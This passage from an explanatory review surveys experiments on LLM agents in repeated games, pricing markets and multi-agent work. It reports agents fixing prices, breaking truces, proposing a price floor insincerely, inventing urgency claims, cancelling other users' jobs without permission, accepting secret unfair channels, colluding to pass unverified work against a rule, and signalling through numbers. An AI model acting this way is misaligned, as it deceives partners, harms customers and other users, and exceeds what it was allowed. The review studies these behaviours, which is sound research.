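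Lorè and colleagues tested this more directly by replaying decisions with the same history and changing only the latest message. They then calculated how likely a model was to switch choices between consecutive rounds. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered that probability by 12.9 points compared with no message. Irrelevant text, beginning "The sky is blue. Grass is green", lowered it by 7.4 points, but the same text presented as a message from the partner raised it by 8.2 points. So Qwen did respond to what the partner wrote, but part of the reduction came from having any text there. For Falcon, the irrelevant text lowered the probability about as much as a real message did.

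However, the models did take the partner's record into account. In another replay, the partner announced either that it would seek the best result for both or that it would put its own score first. If the partner had just cooperated, the selfish announcement made Gemma about 12 percentage points more likely to switch than the friendly one did. If the partner had just defected, the selfish announcement made Gemma about 24 percentage points less likely to switch. A listener that weighs an announcement against the partner's last move should respond to it differently in the two cases.

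In an earlier study, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lorè and Heydari (2026) tested the same models in the Prisoner's Dilemma alone. Messages made average cooperation change more smoothly in 17 of 24 combinations of model and setting. But in some networks of 50 agents, play was less steady with one-word messages than with no messages. One word may be enough in a Stag Hunt because "stag" names the action everyone wants. But one word can't express a condition such as "I'll cooperate as long as you do", which players need in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

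### People who played against GPT-5.2

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) recruited 234 people at two British universities to play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Of these, 180 knowingly played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In each round, each player scored 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 37 and the cooperator nothing. Everyone played seven games, each with an 80% chance of continuing after every round.

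People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds when they could not chat with it. A chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. Chat hardly changed GPT-5.2's opening move. Even without chat, it cooperated in at least 98% of first rounds, while 50–65% of the people did.

This fits the theory well. With these payoffs, a person choosing between grim trigger and permanent defection should try cooperating if there is at least a 27% chance that the partner is playing grim trigger. GPT-5.2 was a good partner all along. People who could chat with it apparently learned this at the start, while those who could not had to find it out slowly by playing. Without chat, both sides cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three. With a chat before each game, the rates were 79% and 83%.

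People also kept nearly all their promises to cooperate, unlike the students in Charness's Prisoner's Dilemma, who met a new partner every round. In a repeated game, keeping a promise benefits a person who expects their partner to reciprocate. But people who had threatened to punish defection did so only about half the time when their partner defected.

Another 54 people chatted with a human partner before every round. They cooperated about 8 points less than those who chatted with GPT-5.2, though the evidence for this difference is borderline and the gap had mostly disappeared by the last three games. The two groups seem to have differed more in their strategies than in how often they cooperated. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of people copied a human partner's last move, and that nobody copied the AI's. The most common strategy against the AI was to cooperate unconditionally, but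 so few partners defected that unconditional and conditional cooperation often looked the same.

The main comparison has one weakness, which is that the people who chatted with GPT-5.2 were in Lancaster and those who played it in silence were in Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos used the same software and instructions in both places and expected little difference between the students. A change of university seems unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points, but the study can't completely separate its effect from the effect of chatting.

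### Signals made only of numbers

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could coordinate without words in *When Numbers Start Talking*. They told pairs of GPT-4o agents to communicate by sending each other ten numbers with no assigned meaning. The agents played the same four types of game as in the cheap-talk study, and each was told to be either cooperative or selfish. The researchers ran 50 single-round games and 20 ten-round games for every combination of personalities and channel.

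The numbers the agents sent as messages were far from random. Buscemi and colleagues measured their entropy on a scale from 0 (completely predictable) to 1 (completely random). In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the messages scored 0.39, while numbers the agents produced without being asked to communicate scored 0.96, almost as high as numbers from a random generator. The agents seemed to take numbers from the payoff table. In Harmony, for instance, 65% of the numbers were 5, the payoff each player gets when both cooperate.

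Buscemi and colleagues conclude that banning ordinary language may not stop agents from coordinating. They may be right, but low entropy in the messages is weak evidence for it. If an agent always sends 5, its messages have zero entropy and tell the listener nothing about what it intends. A better test would swap the numbers between games and check whether the listeners acted differently.

The effects on play were also small and didn't consistently favor cooperation. In the single-round Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of one cooperative and one selfish agent cooperated less when they exchanged ordinary decimal numbers. Two selfish agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated more when they exchanged English messages, but not when they exchanged numbers. The exchanges looked more like the babbling equilibrium than a secret language, though GPT-4o is an old model and a stronger one might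 do better.

### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Unlike cheap talk, which leaves the payoffs unchanged, some arrangements change the game itself. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, compares four of them. Six language models played one another in five games and made more than 50,000 decisions. The scores below, taken from Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, are averages over four games in which individual and common interests conflict. A score of 0 is the result if everyone defects, and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates.

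| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Same partner in every round | 0.587 |
| New partners, with each partner's recent record | 0.321 |
| New partners, with the records of their former partners too | 0.227 |
| Mediator | 0.695 |
| Contract | 0.801 |

Contracts and mediators can make cooperation the best choice even when agents don't trust each other. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both agents might sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 3. If the other agent cooperates, defecting now yields 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. If the other agent defects, cooperating yields 3 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 from defecting. Each agent should therefore cooperate whatever it expects the other to do.

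A mediator chooses moves for agents that delegate to it. Suppose it cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating and at most 1 by playing for itself. If B plays for itself and defects, A gets 1 whether it delegates or defects. A never does worse by delegating than by defecting, so it doesn't need to guess what B will do.

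CoopEval includes a proof that any of the four arrangements can support cooperation among rational agents, provided that everyone prefers cooperation to some equilibrium of the original game. In practice, the models had much more difficulty with some arrangements than others, and they did worst with reputation, the arrangement in which partners changed. An agent had to judge from a new partner's record whether that partner was likely to cooperate. A past defection might mean that the partner was a cheat or that it had been punishing a cheat. Showing the records of the partner's former partners should have helped the agent distinguish the two cases, but it lowered the score further.

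Tewolde suggests that the extra information became clutter. Uncertainty about other players' intentions appeared in the models' written reasoning far more often under reputation than under any other arrangement. The agents also had no way to agree on what should count as bad behavior. The sugar refiners used their meetings to do this, so communication might improve a reputation system even where it does little by itself. CoopEval didn't test this, because free conversation was not among the arrangements it compared. It also tested only one or two versions of each arrangement, so another way of presenting records might work better.

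Tewolde describes a calculation in which the ranking changed as models that earned more became more common. With a fixed partner, a mediator or contracts, the score rose to at least 0.99. With no arrangement, it fell to 0.021 because GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, disappeared from the population.

### Similarity as a reason to cooperate

In Madmoun and Lahlou's Stag Hunt, groups made up of two pairs of related models cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages, compared with 0% for groups of four unrelated models. Models from the same family may respond to a situation in similar ways, which would make it easier for them to choose the same action.

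An agent that knows about the similarity might use it as a reason to cooperate. Let s be the probability that two players in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma make the same choice. If A treats its own choice as evidence about B's, it expects 3s from cooperating and s + 5(1 − s) from defecting, so cooperation is better when s is above 5/7, or about 71%. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory. Critics object that A's choice doesn't cause B's, so A gets more by defecting whatever B has chosen. On their view, similarity should make no difference in a single round.

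*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that nine models generally cooperated more when they saw a higher score for how similar they were to the other player. The effect varied greatly from model to model, and similarity rarely produced cooperation in a game with more than two players. Some models, including versions of Gemini and Grok, cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

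That last result is hard to explain by evidential reasoning, which requires an estimate of the similarity. According to Tewolde, scores from meaningful tests of strategic behavior also had about the same effect as arbitrary random controls, and models tended to overestimate how similar they were to others. The models may have responded to the word "similarity" more as a sign of friendliness than as information. A selfish agent could exploit this by faking a high score.

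### A separate agent for every user

Small games leave out much of what agents do at work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single agent serving several users with teams in which each user has a separate agent, across 77 scenarios where the users need the same limited resource. In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers want to run jobs overnight on a budget too small for all of them. The figures show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result.

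| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents without messages | 7% | 2% |

Messages helped a great deal, but they closed less than half of the gap. One difficulty is that every agent has an incentive to convince the others that its user's work is urgent, whether or not it is, so a claim of urgency conveys little. Farrell and Rabin's example of the job applicant has the same problem. Paliskara and colleagues found that some agents made up claims.

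Many agents also did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents instead cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission 4 to 7 times per run. Runs with such interference usually completed more valuable work. Claude Opus 5 never interfered with other users' jobs without permission.

The experimenters then added a lead agent, which had no jobs of its own, to direct the others and told it to rank jobs by value. Teams serving four or eight users now did better than the single agent. The lead could compare the jobs without favoring any user, which the other agents had not managed by talking among themselves.

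In a second set of scenarios, patients' agents competed for appointments at a full clinic, and direct messages sometimes did harm. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents, which could all read shared patient notes, met the goal in 81.0% of cases without direct messages and 69.5% with them. When one of these teams failed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, one of its agents had all the necessary facts 80% of the time. The agents mostly lacked a clear rule for using the information. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on what other callers reported raised the team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent.

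These comparisons measure the total benefit to all users. An agent that protects its own user's low-value job may reduce that total while doing what its user wants. The single agent avoids this only if everyone trusts it.

### Games with one winner

In a contest with one winner, payoffs are relative, so one player's gain is another's loss. Talk is useless if there are only two players, but in a larger group two players can help each other against the rest, at least for a while. The best-known example is Diplomacy, a board game of private negotiation and unenforceable promises. Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning system, played it at a high human level in 2022.

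A newer game called Cooperate to Compete gives each player a different secret objective, and the first to achieve theirs wins. Players negotiate in private and can break any deal. Researchers ran over 1,100 games with more than 16,000 private conversations, and also had people play against AI agents. People preferred simpler deals and were significantly less reliable partners than the agents. They accepted an offer without a counteroffer 56.3% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the agents.

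A promise in this game is credible only while keeping it serves the player who made it, and because only one player can win, it must eventually stop doing so. The agents' reliability may therefore have been a habit from training rather than a considered strategy. The results support this suspicion, since the win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7% when the researchers changed the agents' negotiating instructions based on what they had observed.

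In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) asked whether models would accept a private channel they knew was unfair. They used Liar's Bar, a four-player bluffing game. Players take turns putting cards face down and claiming that all of them match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and losing a challenge raises a player's risk of elimination. Two players with a private channel can tell each other their cards and leave each other's bluffs unchallenged, while the other two still face challenges.

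The experimenters offered one player such a channel and described it as secret and unfair to the others. A player who accepted chose a partner, who could also refuse. Each of the smallest models received 500 offers, and each of the rest received 100. Ten of the twelve models accepted every offer, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. In games between four of the small models, allies coordinated against the other players and held a lasting lead in points.

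Accepting makes strategic sense, since the channel helps its members and has no downside for them. But the ten models also accepted at least 95% of offers of tools that were open to everyone on equal terms, so some may accept whatever they are offered. To test whether the goal mattered, Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximize survival and points. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the channel 68% of the time instead of always, which suggests that the advantage had influenced its choice. The other nine models still accepted it every time.

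The refusals depended on the offer's wording. When the offer left out the hostile language and any mention of unfairness, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time, even though the same channel would have harmed the other players just as much. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern.

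## AI sellers that agreed on prices

When sellers in a market agree on prices, customers pay more, whereas the models that accepted a secret channel in Liar's Bar could use it only to beat other players. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of three to eight AI agents set prices against one another. Each agent bought at the same wholesale price of 10 and had the goal of maximizing its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors, below which none of them would sell.

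Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also ran the game without a direct channel between the agents. They could still see a public board of listings, and they matched one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weak evidence by themselves, because competing sellers with the same costs also charge the same price, though one close to cost. Anthropic doesn't report how far the matched prices were above the sellers' cost of 10, which is the more important figure. Agents that run on the same model may also choose the same price because they reason alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently named a branch of a software project "mvp-game-loop".

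### How patient the sellers must be

Suppose several sellers offer an identical product, customers buy from the cheapest, and sellers who tie split the customers equally. The product costs 10 and the agreed price is 15. If 120 customers buy in each round, the sellers earn 600 between them, or 200 each if there are three. A seller that charges 14.99 takes all the customers and earns almost 600. If the others respond with a permanent price war, the price falls to cost and the cheat earns nothing from then on. With a discount factor of δ, keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

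200/(1 − δ) ≥ 600, that is, when δ ≥ 2/3.

For n sellers and a total profit of M, each earns M/n a round by keeping the price, or M once by undercutting. The agreement can therefore last if

(M/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ M, which gives δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The minimum is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three, 0.8 for five and 0.875 for eight. Each extra seller makes an agreement harder to sustain, because a seller that cheats gains more customers and gives up a smaller share.

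The condition does not depend on M, so a floor of 11 takes as much patience as a floor of 15. Sellers who can sustain one price above cost can therefore sustain every price up to the monopoly price. They still have to agree on one, and the quickest way is for a seller to propose it. Sellers earn nothing at the competitive price, so one of them can charge 15 for a round to see whether the others follow without losing any profit.

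The condition is much less useful for predicting whether AI sellers will collude. A language model has no interest rate, and the weight it gives future profits depends on its prompt and how long it expects the game to last. Even for a real business, the condition rules out very little. A firm that discounts future profits by 10% a year and resets its prices daily has a daily discount factor of about 0.9997, which is high enough for more than 3,000 sellers to sustain collusion. Slow detection is a more serious obstacle, though a public board of listings removes it. If a seller can undercut the agreed price for two rounds before the others notice, the condition becomes δ² ≥ 1 − 1/n, and eight sellers need a discount factor of about 0.94 instead of 0.875.

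The condition also does not cover agents so alike that they all cheat together. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with messages, they all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which badly reduced their scores.

### Sellers and buyers in an auction

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes agents that could send private messages but were given no suggestion of what to use them for. In each of eight rounds, three buyers submitted sealed bids and three sellers submitted sealed asks, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint between its bid and ask. The prompt told each agent to maximize its profit, explained how to send messages and added that it could stay silent.

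Agents on all 13 models, most of them from 2025, used the channel to propose minimum prices. A GPT-4o seller and a rival went further and agreed to take turns asking the lower price, so that each would win every other round. A Claude Sonnet 4 seller wrote that the group had pushed the clearing price from 66 to 83.

Taking turns requires more patience than splitting the customers in every round. With three sellers in the simple market above, a seller that has just had its turn must either let two rounds pass before its next one or undercut now and take the current round. In units of M, waiting is worth δ² + δ⁵ + δ⁸ + …, and undercutting is worth 1. Waiting is worth at least as much as undercutting only if δ is about 0.755 or higher, compared with 0.67 for equal sharing.

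OpenAI's o3, one of the 13 models tested, also read the logs and scored each agent's conduct for illegality from 0 to 10. Grok 4 scored 7 or more in 75% of games, DeepSeek R1 in 71%, Claude Opus 4 in 36% and Grok 3 Beta in 19%. These scores measure what the agents wrote, not how much prices rose.

The runs in which sellers could not message each other give another reason for caution, because sellers made arrangements with buyers instead. For example, a Claude Opus 4 seller agreed to ask 40 while a buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at 52, and o3 scored this 9 out of 10. But agreeing on a price with a buyer is a normal part of trade. DeepSeek R1 told a buyer that their arrangement would undercut the other sellers, which sounds more like competition than a cartel. The evidence for collusion is much stronger in the games where sellers agreed among themselves.

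### Vending machines at the same location

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench. An agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine business for a simulated year. Its tasks include negotiating with suppliers, stocking the machine and setting prices. In the Arena version, several agents have machines at the same location and can message and trade with one another. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so the market resembles the textbook model of price competition.

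In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in the Arena, and according to Claude World it had recruited all three of its competitors. Later Claude models did the same to varying degrees. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes an agent that considered whether its rivals could report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. It later noted that the collusion had "held perfectly". Opus 4.8 also often threatened a price war against rivals that undercut the agreed price. In one message it said that it and its ally had far larger reserves and would outlast the other seller.

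At least one proposal was insincere. According to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was competing with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed a price floor of $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out within days at a profit. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, which reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64 cents a bottle. If the three had been splitting the customers equally, winning all of them would have nearly tripled Sol's profit until the others reacted.

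This is an example of Aumann's objection, because an honest seller would have made the same proposal. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its runs, the GPT model broke two, and Kimi broke one.

The Arena's incentives may explain some of this. *Andon Labs*, a reference page, reports that in the tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the prompt threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. An agent's payoff therefore depends partly on how it performs relative to the others. An agreement that raises every seller's profit by the same amount leaves an agent's rank unchanged, but the agent can improve its rank a great deal by breaking the agreement first. The 1 − 1/n condition assumes that sellers care only about their own profit, so it probably overstates a cartel's stability in this contest.

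### What happened when Anthropic changed the training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 traces some of the misconduct in Vending-Bench to the training of the previous model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and found that this training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty. It left the training out for Opus 4.8.

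Andon Labs found none of the deception or power-seeking in the newer model, Opus 4.8, that it had seen in other recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than they had. It also performed much worse as a manager in the single-agent test. At the "high" setting for reasoning effort, it finished with $5,787, compared with $7,971 for Opus 4.7. At "max", it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937. Andon Labs suspects that the gap was larger at "max" partly because long reasoning filled the model's working memory and forced it to condense its notes more often.

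Price fixing cannot explain why Opus 4.7 earned more than Opus 4.8 in the single-agent test, because that test has no rival sellers to collude with. Opus 4.8 earned less partly because it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and accepted prices roughly twice as high from suppliers. The same training had apparently taught Opus 4.7 to resist scams, to bargain and to mislead, and Anthropic is now trying to teach the useful skills without the dishonesty. The two models may also differ in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of that training.

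The improvement didn't carry over to the next model Andon Labs tested. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. The gap is large, but with so few runs, some of it could be chance.

### High prices without messages

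Economists were studying collusion between pricing programs before language models could negotiate. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that two programs using Q-learning could learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. A Q-learning program tries different prices, updates its estimate of the long-run profit from each one in each situation, and gradually favors the most profitable. In 2024, Fish and colleagues found the same result with language models, which may also reach these higher prices faster. The wording of the prompt affected how far prices rose, but they stayed above the competitive level.

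Those sellers were nearly identical to one another, which real competitors rarely are. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether collusion survives when the sellers differ. Most of the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1. Each saw its own prices, sales and profits but not the formula for demand. The prompt told each agent how far ahead to maximize profit, which made it patient or short-sighted.

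| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One large model, one smaller model | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
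| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The first two rows support the theory of repeated games, since only the patient agents colluded. The 10% for a mixed pair is more than the textbook condition allows. Under that condition, which assumes identical products, a seller that ignores the future has a discount factor of zero and would keep an agreement only if it received the whole market. In Keppo and colleagues' model, the products differ somewhat, and a short-sighted seller's best price rises when its rival charges more. A patient agent that keeps its price high can therefore raise a short-sighted rival's price without the rival's cooperation.

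Unequal access to data weakened price agreements more than unequal patience did. An agent that can't see its rival's past prices has the same trouble detecting cheating as the sugar refiners had. A difference in model size hardly mattered. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, although they took longer to settle than two models of the same size did.

The number of sellers mattered a great deal. The jump from 22% to 36% with a third seller may partly reflect the lower competitive price it is measured against. With five sellers, lasting collusion never emerged within the experiment. Difficulty converging on one price just by watching each other is a more likely reason than impatience. The minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion rises only from 0.67 with three sellers to 0.8 with five, so agents patient enough for three would often be patient enough for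 five.

How a seller connects a language model to the market can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of an identical product. Agents that read the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period kept prices high against copies of themselves. Other agents saw only a summary of past results and, every 25 periods, set the probabilities that a program used to draw their prices. These agents moved toward the competitive price. An agent that sees a rival's successive prices can easily recognize an invitation to charge more, while in a summary a failed attempt at a high price mostly looks like a loss.

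The second arrangement is also cheaper, because the seller queries the model less often, but sellers may still choose the first if it earns them more. In some mixed markets, one agent kept returning to a high price while the other charged a little less and took the customers. Both prices stayed above cost, though the agents had nothing like an agreement. Bichler and colleagues avoid calling such patterns collusion because the word has a legal meaning.

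Most of the conventional learning programs tested ended up near the competitive price, which seems to contradict the 2020 result. Differences in the programs and markets explain much of the discrepancy. One standard method, UCB, kept prices near the maximum when it played against itself, and the Q-learning results come from markets with differentiated products.

### What a channel adds

Messages can help sellers reach an agreement, but they can't make a seller keep one it would gain by breaking, because they don't change the profit from undercutting. Anthropic's agents had explicit price floors by the third round in groups of up to eight, whereas groups of five in Keppo and colleagues' markets, where agents couldn't communicate, never colluded for long. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and markets, but it agrees with laboratory results for human sellers,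 where chat made the most difference in groups too large to collude without it.

A channel also lets sellers agree on an unequal split of the market, which can sustain a cartel whose members are not equally patient. A seller with share s of the market earns sM a round by cooperating and M once by cheating, so it will cooperate if s is at least 1 − δ. If two sellers have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4, the patient one needs at least 10% of the market and the impatient one at least 60%. An equal split would fail, but giving the impatient seller 60% and the patient one 40% would satisfy both.

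Some division of the market works if the sum of 1 − δ over all the sellers is no more than 1. When the sellers are equally patient, this is the condition derived earlier. Sellers who only watch each other's prices would struggle to find such a division, because charging the same price tends to split the customers evenly. Sellers who can talk might divide the customers by product or take turns, and agents proposed both in these experiments. Differences in patience may therefore protect customers less when sellers can talk, though Keppo and colleagues did not test this.

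A communication channel helps sellers least when they are few and similar and can see each other's prices, because they may collude without one. A channel can also hurt a trusting seller, as when Sol proposed a price floor intending to undercut it. Messages also leave a written record that could be evidence of an agreement, which the law treats very differently from parallel pricing.

### Whether collusion outlasts its cause

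If agents have colluded, their owner might remove the incentive to collude or replace one of them. Cahyono (2026) tested both remedies in *Sticky Collusion*, though not in a market. Pairs of agents checked Python functions and then judged each other's work. A rule allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete log of the check. Since the logs ran to at least 2,000 characters and each message could hold only 200, an agent that obeyed the rule always had to reject the work. But a correct verdict earned 10 points and most of the work was sound, so accepting usually earned the points. Cahyono counted a round as collusive if both agents accepted.

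Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and replayed it from that point under different conditions, using 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents are aware of it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
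| 10-point penalty, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| New partner, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| New partner, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Agents needed the reward to start colluding, since pairs that had never received one never colluded. Once started, collusion continued without the reward because of the agents' memory. Deleting only part of that memory (the chat, the private notes or the reasons for past verdicts) ended collusion in one of nine cases. In a small follow-up with GPT-6-Luna, collusion lasted only while the agents could still remember rewarded rounds.

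Although the results for a new partner were zero, the two agents behaved differently. Without the reward, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent still did in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. With the reward, the newcomer soon learned to accept it too. Collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 when both agents were new. DeepSeek pairs always colluded within five rounds in either case. Collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer came from another model family.

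The most effective remedy was to fix the rule's underlying problem. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs, former colluders accepted planted faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

These results may not carry over to price fixing. An agent that accepted unverified work usually gained from doing so whatever its partner did, so it didn't need its partner's cooperation. But a seller that keeps charging a cartel price after its partner has gone loses its customers, which gives it a strong reason to stop. Earlier research found that collusion between Q-learning sellers was fragile when they met a new rival, because each had adapted to the rival it trained with. Cahyono also selected pairs that had started colluding within ten rounds, and slower pairs might have stopped colluding more easily.

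Cahyono tried two market games with GPT-6-Luna, but neither gave a usable test. New agents did not behave competitively to begin with, so high prices after a change could not show that an old agreement had survived. This also suggests that resetting the agents may not break up a cartel.

### Do the simulations invite collusion?

One objection is that the experimenters strongly encouraged this behavior. They told agents to maximize profit, let many of them message their rivals, and gave customers and regulators no way to object. The auction prompt described each agent as only an execution algorithm and assigned risk checks to another system. Opus 4.8 was often aware that it was in a simulation and sometimes used this to justify fixing prices, so it might not behave the same way in a real market.

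In *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, a co-founder of Andon Labs replies that people know when they are playing a game, but it is less clear that models can reliably distinguish a simulation from reality or would act differently if they could. This is a fair reason for concern, though it does not show how models behave in real shops.

The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the same set-up produced different behavior in different models. Andon Labs reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to collude and gave ethical reasons, while Opus 4.8, when it declined, seemed to do so mainly to avoid being caught. Opus 5 identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act but later moved toward it. Collusion also doesn't require a communication channel or a threat of shutdown, since the patient agents in the silent markets colluded without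 either.

Instructions still strongly influence agents, which gives owners some control. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to a prompt telling them to avoid collusion. But Cahyono cites an experiment in another kind of market where a rule worked when it was enforced and was unreliable when it was only in the prompt. An owner who tells an agent to obey the law would presumably see less collusion than these simulations did, but relying on the instruction alone would be risky.

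The simulations are poor evidence of how often AI sellers collude in practice. Companies have begun using language models to set prices. Anthropic let Claude run a small shop, and Delta Air Lines has announced that generative AI will help set some domestic fares. But as Keppo and colleagues point out, these uses are too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

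## What AI agents gained from a shared forum

Each AI seller stood to gain by undercutting the others, but that may only partly explain why they broke their agreements. AI agents can also communicate badly when they all want the same result. Experiments without a conflict of interest show how much of a failure among competitors might have happened even if they had not been competing.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

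Anthropic gave 45 agents an identical prompt, which asked them to find vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) in 15 open-source software projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. These are the results for Claude Mythos Preview:

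| | Agents with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

The forum group found almost 13 times as many flaws but used four times as many tokens, so it found about three times as many flaws per token. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and their number roughly measures how much work the agents did.

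Even that is misleading, because the two groups searched different areas. Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in each project's core directories, and about half of the forum group's findings were elsewhere. In the core directories, the forum group found roughly 133 flaws, or 4.9 per million tokens. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this measure. The forum group still looks somewhat better, especially since its token count includes searches outside the core. But 21 is a small number, and chance could easily have made it several higher or lower.

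Much of the forum group's advantage therefore came from choosing where to search, which agents can also do without a forum. The experiment didn't include a group of 45 agents that could search anywhere but not communicate. Such agents might have wasted effort by all picking the same places. A forum can help agents spread out but doesn't guarantee it. When Anthropic asked another group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program, even though they could communicate.

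The forum agents also built their own tools and learned to specialize in particular kinds of flaws. Anthropic expects such specialization to beat uncoordinated searching in the future. In this run, the forum group found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so either specializing did little to speed up the search, or it offset the slowdown as the easiest flaws ran out.

The independent agents found 21 flaws, 12 of which the forum group also found. Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary because so few flaws appeared on both lists, but the independent search added only nine new flaws using 6.5 million tokens. At its usual rate, the forum group would have found about 64 more with the same number of tokens.

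The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* covers this experiment alongside the case of the OpenAI agents discussed later, which used attacks that other agents had posted on a message board.

### When one agent's work affects another's

Agents that write software together depend on one another much more than agents that look for flaws, where one agent's miss doesn't spoil another's search. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. Although the agents could message each other at any time, pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that built both features.

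Messages made the agents' edits less likely to clash but didn't raise the success rate. The agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises, and misjudged their partners' plans. A single agent avoids these problems because it knows its own plans.

Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game using shared code. In large groups running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, agents proposed hundreds of changes, but few made it into the game. Agents running newer models got most of their changes accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did this largely by staying out of one another's files, and only Claude Sonnet 5 agents managed it while working on the same files. The games were bad in every case. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes the evidence on whether teams outperform single agents as mixed and highly dependent on the task.

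### Facts that no agent has alone

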